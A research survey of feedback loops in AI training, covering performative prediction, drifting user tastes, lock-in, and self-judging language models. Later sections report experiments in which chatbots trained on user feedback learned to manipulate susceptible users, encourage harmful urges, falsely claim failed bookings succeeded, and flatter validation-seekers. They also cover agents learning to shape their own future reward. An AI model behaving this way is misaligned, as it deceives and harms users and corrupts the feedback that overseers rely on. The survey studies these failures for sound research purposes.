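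The exact steering term includes this kind of gain because g covers all of the policy's outputs. The simplified version leaves it out because it includes only an answer's effect on its own score. The team simplified the term to save computation, but as a result their language-model experiments tested a safer objective than the one in their theory. If raters like flattery more than the reward model predicts, even the simplified version will reinforce flattery as an underrated behavior.

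Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems come to influence their own future data. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the system learns as if the incentive did not exist. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperates, it loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point at the next step. The designers want it to consider only the current step, so it should never cooperate.

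Agents trained with a simple learning method mostly passed this test. The team then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate even though their individual goal had not changed, because the selection favoured copies that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. Agents trained with a different method failed in three of five runs even without selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Setting a short-term goal evidently does not ensure that a system ignores the future.

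Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender whose choices changed both what users liked and which users came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Among systems with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that the problem may not show up in weak systems. They also tried moving each learner between copies of its environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

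Ordinary RLHF is short-sighted, much like the agents that passed. Ignoring the steering term lets the policy run into the reward model's errors, but it also keeps training from directly rewarding the policy for shaping its future ratings. FPO adds that incentive deliberately, and a company could add it by accident if it trained several versions of a chatbot and kept the one with the best ratings a month later.

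In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analyse agents that know how their actions will affect the goal they are learning. They call the learning process "riggable" if the agent's choices can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. In their example, a child will accept whatever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banker, a goal worth 10 points, and the father would recommend doctor, worth 1. The child asks the mother even if doing so loses a point, because 9 is more than 1. But if either goal were held fixed, asking the father would have been better because it avoids that loss.

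An agent may also avoid learning. In a simulated version where both parents would say doctor, the agent asked neither. As long as it remained uncertain, becoming a banker still counted for half of its reward, so it became one without asking. FPO has a similar effect when it avoids overrated answers, because this keeps the reward model from receiving the ratings that would lower their scores.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on what people would have said if the agent had not acted. For a chatbot, a rough equivalent would be to train the reward model only on ratings of a fixed model's answers, so that the policy's own answers could not influence it. But this would give up the ratings of the current policy's answers that iterated RLHF is meant to collect.

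## Performative prediction and where repeated retraining settles

Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory, studies where a feedback loop would end up if it kept running, which an experiment with four rounds, or even 500, can't show. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a customer to be a high risk and charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on defaults that it helped to cause. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which such retraining settles on a model, but that model can be a poor one.

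### Stable and optimal models

Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Retraining picks whichever model would have done best on the data from its predecessor:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data from its own deployment gives the same model back:

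θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

The formulas for stability and optimality differ only in what the data depend on. A company can test whether its model is stable by retraining on the current data and checking whether another model fits them better. To test whether the model is optimal, it would have to know how people would react to every other model it might have released. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this makes optimality much harder to certify than stability.

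### When retraining converges

Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, and the data it then receives have the average 1 + εθ. With squared loss the best prediction is the average, so each retraining replaces θ with

θ' = 1 + εθ

The table starts from θ = 0.

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 6.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 15.9 |

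With ε = 0.5, the prediction's distance from 2 halves every round, so the model would end up at 2 from any starting point. With ε = 1.1, each round adds more than the one before, so the prediction grows without limit.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least γ. Any set of data then singles out one best model. The loss must also be smooth: its gradient, which tells training which way to move, changes by at most L times any change in the data or the parameters. Finally, people's response must be ε-sensitive:

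W₁(D(θ), D(θ')) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ'‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A small change in the model may therefore cause only a proportionally small change in the data.

If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from θ, these conditions imply

‖G(θ) − G(θ')‖ ≤ (εL/γ) × ‖θ − θ'‖

When ε is below γ/L, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Repeated retraining therefore converges to a unique stable model at a linear rate, meaning the distance to that model shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round. Squared loss has γ = L = 2, so the threshold in the example is ε = 1.

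If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. With a linear loss, the model can alternate between −1 and 1 indefinitely, however weakly the data respond to it. The model can also alternate if the data respond abruptly. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts at most one half, and 0 otherwise. Each retrained model then predicts the previous outcome, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists.

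The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, each round's error affects the next round's data, and the model keeps fluctuating around the stable point. In the one-number example, if sampling adds error with variance v each round, the long-run variance is v/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.3v for ε = 0.5 and 5.3v for ε = 0.9. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which applies the framework to language models that shape their own later training data, treats this accumulation of uncertainty as the central difficulty.

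Lock-in cannot happen when the theorem's conditions hold, because retraining leads to the same model from every starting point, so later rounds erase the effects of early accidents. Lock-in requires at least two stable points. The chatbot that can lose the better of its two styles after three unlucky ratings has two such points, "always A" and "always B", because its loss is not strongly convex. While the chatbot uses only one style, any low score for the other fits the data equally well.

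### Why a stable model can be a bad one

In the one-number example the stable model is also the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. In a simplified version, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ. The stable and optimal values are

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε)

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε)

When μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts a 64% chance of heads, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 75% when the true probability is 67.5%, yet its squared loss is slightly lower, at 0.225 against 0.230. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A model that is optimal in this sense can therefore steer people towards predictable behaviour.

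Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss changes slowly with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the bound on their distance can be too loose to be informative, and that retraining can converge to the worst model available.

Their example is abstract, but it can describe a chatbot's skill at writing poems. Let θ be the skill, from 0 to 1, and z the number of poems users ask for. Better poems attract more requests, with z = 0.75θ. The company's loss is the cost of the skill minus its benefit:

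θ²/2 − θz

For any fixed demand the best skill is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies the skill by 0.75 and it shrinks towards zero. All the conditions for convergence hold. But when demand adjusts to the model, the loss is −0.25θ², which is lowest at full skill and highest at zero skill. Starting from θ = 1, the first retraining lowers the loss from −0.25 to −0.28 before demand changes. Users then ask for fewer poems, and the loss rises to −0.14.

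Once the loop has settled, nobody asks for poems, and poetry looks worthless in the data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model.

Extreme models can be stable too. Suppose the prediction in the runaway example can't exceed 10. With ε = 1.1, it climbs to 10 and stays there, because the data then average 12 and 10 is the closest allowed value. Probabilities also have limits. A chatbot that begins every reply with the same phrase has reached such a limit, and training it to imitate its own replies will keep it there. A loop that has stopped changing may therefore be degenerate, and a company that waits for its model to settle could end up with one that is locked in.

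### Whether the theorem covers preference training

Wolf and colleagues discuss this in an appendix to their experiments on iterated RLHF. In their version, θ is the reward model's parameters, and deploying a reward model means training a policy against it and collecting comparisons of that policy's answers. They argue that this process generally isn't ε-sensitive, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy, and so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) similarly argues that the best policy for a language model can change abruptly when the reward changes slightly.

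The KL penalty turns the jump into a slope. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by d, the optimal policy gives the better one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/β))

which rises by at most 1/(4β) per unit of reward. The response is therefore never infinitely sharp, and *The Policy Cliff* also proves that rewarding entropy limits how fast the best policy can change. But the theorem requires ε to be small as well as finite. With β = 0.1, raising d from 0 to 0.001 moves the better answer's share from 50% to 50.25%. With the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, the same change moves it to 99.995%. Their argument is therefore right in practice for weak penalties, although real training stops before it reaches the optimum and so reacts less sharply.

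A stronger objection is that the theorem's conditions are stricter than convergence requires. Convergence depends on whether the new data change the best reward model, and even large shifts in the data may leave it unchanged. Hardt proves this for several standard losses. Suppose deployment changes how often each case appears but not how people respond to it. A sufficiently flexible model trained on unlimited data then learns the same thing from any mix of cases, as long as no case disappears entirely.

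The same reasoning applies to comparisons of answers. If raters' tastes are fixed, the policy determines which answers they see but not which of two given answers they prefer. A flexible reward model could then learn the right scores from any policy that still produced every kind of answer, even if the policy changed abruptly between rounds. This helps explain why Wolf and colleagues' reward models kept improving even though the sensitivity condition probably failed. It also suggests that trouble could come from reward models that are too small, answers that have disappeared from the data, and tastes that change with exposure.

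Strong convexity is also in doubt. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold globally for large neural reward models. Even in a simple Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so no single set of scores is best unless a further penalty is added. Measuring changes in a model by its parameters is also awkward for neural networks, since very different parameters can give identical outputs. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) therefore treat the data as depending on the model's predictions instead.

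The original framework has no memory either, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because the world reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This assumption roughly fits a loop that restarts from the SFT model in every round, where the latest reward model largely determines the new policy. It fails when each round continues training from the latest policy, because the same reward model can then lead to different policies depending on earlier training.

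Wolf and colleagues suggest that a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, since it would still be the best one after a policy had trained against it. But "best" here means only that it matches the raters' choices better than other models of its kind, so it can still be too small or share the raters' mistakes.

Performative optimality would be an even odder goal here. A reward model's loss measures how poorly it predicts raters' choices, and those choices are easiest to predict when one answer is plainly worse. A reward model would therefore have a low loss if the policy trained against it regularly produced one sensible answer and one useless one.

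### Which signals retraining favours

Hardt also studied what happens when the model does change people's responses. Suppose the average rating of an answer x is s(x) + εf(x), where f(x) is the rating the current model predicts. The part s(x), which doesn't depend on the model, is what Hardt calls a stable signal. If training uses squared loss and adds a penalty of δ × f(x)² for large predictions, the next model is

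f'(x) = [s(x) + εf(x)] / (1 + δ)

For positive ε, this converges whenever ε is below 1 + δ, and it settles at

s(x) / (1 + δ − ε)

In the runaway example, where s = 1 and ε = 1.1, adding a penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the model settle at 2.5. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty stops the feedback from growing without limit. The predicted ratings end up too high or too low, but their order follows the stable signal. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality, yet repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

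In this setup, a developer can measure the feedback after two retrainings. With ε = 0.5 and no penalty, the model moves from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. The second step is half as long as the first, and the developer can use this ratio to calculate ε and the stable point of 2. A second step longer than the first, such as 1.1 after 1, would be an early warning of a runaway loop. In a real product, sampling noise and changes in the user base would make this measurement less reliable.

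The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for all answers. Suppose answer A has a stable signal of 1 and feedback of 0.8, while the better answer B has a signal of 1.2 and feedback of 0.5. Without a penalty, A settles at 5 and B at 2.4, so the worse answer ranks higher. A penalty of δ = 1 still leaves A slightly ahead, but with δ = 2, B ranks first. Habits that people quickly come to like would have the same kind of advantage as A.

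A stable signal includes anything about people's ratings that doesn't depend on the model, such as a lasting fondness for flattery or confident answers. Retraining would strengthen those preferences as dependably as a preference for accuracy. Hardt's result also assumes that every answer keeps appearing in the data, so it doesn't rule out exposure bias.

### Stability for any response, using several models

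The 2020 theorem requires the data to respond weakly and gradually to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed this requirement by letting a company choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

Their proof uses no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret is the amount by which its total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps this excess growing more slowly than T, so the average excess goes to zero. If a company deploys T models produced by such an algorithm and then uses each of them equally often, the mixture is stable up to an error of

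regret / T

whatever the response to the models. The reason is that these algorithms already guarantee low regret against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and people's reactions can't be worse than that.

In the example with the sudden response, a model retrained only on the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1. If it starts from 0 and is retrained on all outcomes so far, it predicts 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. No single model is stable, but a mixture of these models is nearly stable and, in this case, also close to optimal. Keeping old data had a similar stabilizing effect on the small-network loop that Gauthier and colleagues simulated.

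Farina and Perdomo extend the guarantee to several companies whose models affect one another's data, and to people who react to the whole history of models. They say it helps explain why common training methods don't cause runaway loops, but that depends on the definition of "runaway". Their results for these methods confine the parameters to a bounded region, and the prediction stuck at 10 in the capped example above would count as stable. They also acknowledge that a stable solution can have the highest possible loss.

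The mixtures can require many deployments. For gradient descent on a convex loss, the error after T deployments is at most

1.5 × GD / √T

where G is the largest gradient and D the width of the parameter region. If GD = 1, an error of 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduced this number for small models by repeatedly cutting away part of the region where good models could lie. Their method needs roughly d × log(1/error) deployments for a model with d parameters, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the required error is very small. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a model with 10 parameters would need about 46 deployments to reach an error of 0.01.

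Their second result connects mixtures to the original theorem by showing that, when εL/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model. This includes the case where εL/γ equals 1, in which ordinary retraining may not converge.

Language models have too many parameters for the faster method to be practical. It would need more than 300 million deployments for the smaller reward model in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, which had 70 million parameters. The slower method's bound doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, but 22,500 deployments would still take almost 13 years at Cursor's pace of one every five hours. Both calculations also assume a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

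## When users' preferences and choice of model change too

The proofs about people choosing among a model's outputs assume that those people's tastes don't change. Real users may come to like whatever a model already writes, so that a style they did not originally prefer becomes permanent. They may also switch to a model that suits them better, and then each model learns from a different audience.

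### Tastes that follow the model

Wei and colleagues describe each possible output x by a list of features φ(x), such as its tone and topic, and users' shared taste by a list of weights w. The reward of an output is the match between the two, w · φ(x). In each round, users choose among the model's outputs by the Luce rule and the model retrains on their picks. Taste then moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

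w_{t+1} = (1 − β) × w_t + β × (average of φ(x) under p_{t+1})

Suppose a model writes in two styles, A and B, that share no features. Users start with a slight preference for A, which wins 52.5% of comparisons between the styles. They choose from very many options, and β is 0.1. The table shows A's share of the outputs from two starting points.

| Round | A starts at 45% | A starts at 35% |
|---|---|---|
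| 0 | 45% | 35% |
| 5 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 66% | 32% |
| 15 | 84% | 15% |
| 20 | 97% | 2% |

With fixed tastes, A would win from both starting points. Here the outcome depends on whether A starts above or below about 40%. From 35%, A gains at first because users prefer it. But they are reading mostly B, and by the fourth round they have come to prefer B.

Without reference data, any single output can become a permanent end state. As with fixed tastes, the model stops changing once users like all its outputs equally, which is always true if it produces only one. Users who see only that output then drift towards liking it. A system with a thousand distinguishable outputs therefore has a thousand such end states, and which one it reaches depends on its history. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". The exception is a pair of outputs with identical features. Users always like them equally,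 so they can coexist in any proportion.

The theorem behind winner lock-in covers only outputs that already dominate. If outputs have no features in common, then for the theorem to apply, the winner must start with more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and users' taste must already be close to it. The two-style example shows that an output can win with a much smaller initial advantage, but the theorem does not cover such cases.

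Reference data can remove the dependence on history. In the example, if more than a third of each training set comes from an even mixture of the two styles, both runs end at 50-50. Wei and colleagues prove a general version by the same kind of argument that Perdomo and colleagues used for repeated retraining. If η is the share of curated data and τ measures how sharply users choose, their condition is

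η × [2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) + 4τe^{4τ}] < 1

This is far stricter than the example needs. With the example's value of τ = 1, it requires reference data to make up 99.7% of the training set.

### The loop with real generators and simulated users

Wei and colleagues ran this loop with an image generator and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using a formula to simulate the users. When the users initially preferred only aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred only cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of each training set was real pictures, the classes stayed nearly even from both starting points. When half was real, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%. A second type of generator changed more slowly, reaching 58–59% aeroplanes by the tenth round in each of three runs. After ten rounds of retraining only on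 those of its own texts picked by simulated users who preferred sport, GPT-2 wrote about sport more than 90% of the time.

These runs provide little information about drifting taste, because taste hardly drifted. It moved 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds about 82% of its weight still came from the starting value. The simulated users also began with an extreme preference. The results are therefore mostly the same as with fixed tastes. In a more informative variant, taste moved 30% of the way each round. This slowed the takeover, because users first adapted to a model that still drew all ten classes. As aeroplanes became more common, taste moved back towards them and the takeover resumed.

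The experiments also differ from the theory at both settings of τ. With τ = 5, where users chose very sharply, the theorem guarantees a single end state only if curated data make up less than about one part in ten billion, yet the generator stayed stable with 10%. With τ = 1, the equations predict that aeroplanes would exceed 90% within about five rounds, but the classes were still close to balanced after 20. Each round of fine-tuning apparently passed on only a small part of users' selection, so real loops may lock in much more slowly than the equations predict.

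The team also designed a reference set to keep four chosen classes above 8% each. It worked with 33% reference data, whereas an even mix of all ten classes failed at 50%. But the designed set contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so it protected only the classes its designers had named.

### How far exposure changes people

The size of β for real people has to be measured. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

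*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which attitudes again moved towards a biased assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. By contrast, the slanted video recommendations that Liu and colleagues tested barely affected policy attitudes. One possible reason for the difference is that people who accept a writing suggestion put the argument in their own text. Participants in both writing studies took the survey straight after the task, so the results do not show how long the shift lasts.

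In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to a machine and then to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65% of new groups as sad.

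Noise in the training labels caused this amplification. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3% bias toward "sad", the classifier reproduced the 3% bias. When the labels were random with the same bias, it labelled every group sad. The same thing happens when a model that always gives its best guess labels every woman in the healthcare photographs a nurse.

New participants then judged 300 groups, seeing the classifier's answer to each one after giving their own. They answered "more sad" 50% of the time beforehand, 56% on average while seeing the classifier's answers, and 61% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no detectable shift. Both the source of the answers and their label affected the bias. It also grew, though less, when participants were told that the classifier's answers came from people, or that people's answers came from the classifier.

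People followed machines much more strongly in some tasks than in others. In another experiment, an algorithm overstated the share of dots moving to the right by 25 percentage points, and people's own estimates rose by only about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, so learning from a machine can also make people more accurate.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect but measured only part of it. They did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. The original participants also largely corrected their bias with practice, and most of the bias behind their 53% came from the first quarter of the trials.

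A bigger gap is that these experiments measured opinions and judgements, while the model of drifting taste is about which answers people like. The nearest evidence is work by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports their finding that flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict and increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. That would strengthen the signal for flattery in the next round. But it doesn't show that reading flattery creates a taste for it, since people may have liked it from the start.

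### From shifted opinions to lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such loops will eventually lock whole populations into false beliefs. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. Users keep taking noisy measurements, and they also adopt the AI's estimate after multiplying its stated confidence by a trust factor λ₂. The AI learns from the users' estimates in the same way, with a trust factor λ₁. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own earlier ones, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly.

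After one full circuit, a unit of the AI's confidence comes back as

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

units. Above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add to it only steadily. Early errors then carry so much weight that later evidence cannot correct them, and with probability 1 the group settles on a value other than the truth. At or below 1, it finds the truth. With 100 users, trust factors just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

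The result depends heavily on how the AI combines users' ratings. The formula adds up users' confidence, which treats their ratings as independent evidence. If the AI averaged instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final value is, so the group could lock in to a value close to the correct one.

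Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and broadcast the summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how language models behave when instructed to trust an authority, but it is weak evidence about people.

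Their most valuable evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT on a separate website. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' own messages were. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. When a new version replaced an old one, the trend in variety turned downward in all three cases they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates once the team controlled for who the users were, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

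This is an observation of a deployed system, so it deserves more weight than the simulation. But a feedback loop is only one possible cause of the change in what people wrote around the time of an update. A new version may also be better at some tasks and so attract different requests. Qiu and colleagues also had no evidence that OpenAI trained the new versions on these conversations; they assumed that WildChat resembled ChatGPT use in general. They call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

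### Training that singles out susceptible users

A model can also exploit differences between users without changing anybody's taste. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small and old. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the urges. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

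The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding standard safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. In a travel-booking task, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the trained model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly did not detect these changes.

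The model could single out the minority because each conversation included background about the user, which often hinted at how suggestible they were. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens without such clues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in conversation with simulated users, and varied the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 real posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be in the wrong.

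Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters at fault. Training with no validation-seekers left that figure unchanged, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3–4 points. The model could tell the two kinds of poster apart as well as before, but it sided with both more often. Asking for honesty barely helped. Among posters at fault, the figure rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request.

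When users stated their goals during training, targeting returned. The model sided with at least 96% of those who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. The later work thus supports Williams and colleagues when users' wishes are visible to the model. When those wishes are hidden, a minority's wishes change the answers that everyone gets. A chatbot that remembers its users probably falls between these two cases.

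Both experiments used language models as users. Released models provide some supporting evidence. Zhang and colleagues checked models trained for empathy with reinforcement learning, and five of the six usable ones were more likely than their base models to side with at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Those models also differed from their base models in other ways, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

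### When different audiences train different models

People's choice of chatbot also affects who gives each model feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiral that needs three conditions. Political identity must influence which model people use, feedback from each model's users must cause lasting changes in that model, and the resulting differences between models must influence which one people choose next.

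Their evidence that politics influences the choice of model comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The gap between the parties was 10 percentage points in an initial task and 20 in a later, paid one.

To test the effect of feedback, the team trained two copies of each of three models on simulated ratings based on opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. The team asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five runs per model, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the average difference between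 the copies matched the politics of their audiences. The Qwen copies disagreed almost as often on subjects that the team had left out of the feedback.

These figures show that the mechanism can work, but they probably overstate its strength today. A 20-point gap in a market with two equally popular models would produce audiences split 60 to 40, not 90 to 10. The simulated feedback was also unrealistically uniform. Each simulated Democrat preferred whichever available answer had the most support among Democrats, so an answer backed by a bare majority of the party won every time. With gentler training, the copies disagreed on only 3–4% of the questions. Some of the disagreement must also come from chance in training, but the main test didn't measure how much because it had no pair of copies trained on the same audience.

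In a smaller test, the team trained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

When all the feedback is replaced, both copies learn from the same population, so they should nearly agree, and the remaining 3.8% disagreement is a rough guide to the role of chance. The middle rows are more useful. With 75% of the feedback replaced, the audiences are roughly comparable to a 60-to-40 split, and the copies still disagreed on 10% of the questions. But the team ran each condition only once, on a single very small model, so the exact figures could easily change.

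Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice such differences and switch models because of them. Törnberg and colleagues simulated that step with 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences grew when each model learned from its own users, and largely stopped growing when the team shuffled the feedback among the models. Whether the spiral started depended on how sensitive users were to political differences. The human experiment could not determine that sensitivity, because a given gap in choices may reflect strong reactions to slight differences or weak reactions to large ones. Plausible values for it fell on both sides of the tipping point.

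One model might also serve both audiences by giving them different answers. When the team trained models on feedback that named each user's party, Mistral changed its answer according to the party on 19–24% of new questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B on only 3–4%. These figures come from one training run per model. This behavior resembles the targeting that appears when users' wishes are visible, and it would divide users even if the products looked the same.

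A company can pool feedback from all its own users fairly easily, but keeping rival companies' models from drifting apart might require shared reference data or common standards. Pooling also makes it more important which users are in the pool. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all users trained one model, and those who wanted validation made it more lenient even towards people who had asked to hear that they were wrong.

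## When a model judges its own outputs

A company can also have the model score its own answers instead of using human raters. This makes each round of training cheap and fast, but it removes the people who might have objected to a bad habit. Whether the loop still corrects errors depends on how closely the model's scores match the actual quality of its answers.

### Training on self-assigned scores

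Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Then, in each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. It graded each of its own answers three times, and the team averaged the grades. Each grade was out of five, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a preference pair, unless they tied. The team then used DPO to train the latest version of the model on these pairs, which produced the next version.

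| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human-written answers and grading examples) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 (first self-graded round) | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 (second self-graded round) | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates may overstate the method's gains, because GPT-4 decided the wins and automatic judges tend to favour longer answers. Later versions also did better in a small blind test with the researchers as raters, but the model made little progress in mathematics. The agreement column shows that the model became a slightly better judge without new grading examples, so a self-judging loop can improve its own signal, at least for two rounds. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off, and they left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading.

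Later methods changed how the model judges its outputs. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), one successor also has the model evaluate its own judgments. In the paper's own method, the model grades mathematical solutions step by step. Chen et al. (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replaced written grades with the score that DPO computes from the model's own probabilities, and corrected for answer length. Their model had only 8 billion parameters but won 27.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on a version of the test that adjusts for length.

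### Self-preference and being right

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers more favourably than their quality warrants. The fact that a judge often chooses its own answers doesn't prove this, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted outside rating of the same answer. If the judge gives its answer a 9 and the outside rating is also 9, the score is accurate, but if the outside rating is 7, the judge has overrated the answer by two points.

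Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the problem by comparing only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers that 20 other models gave to 100 questions. Each of the 20 then judged pairs in which its own answer and a rival's had scored within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the answers in either order. The researchers took the rate at which each judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge picked a given answer when other models had written both.

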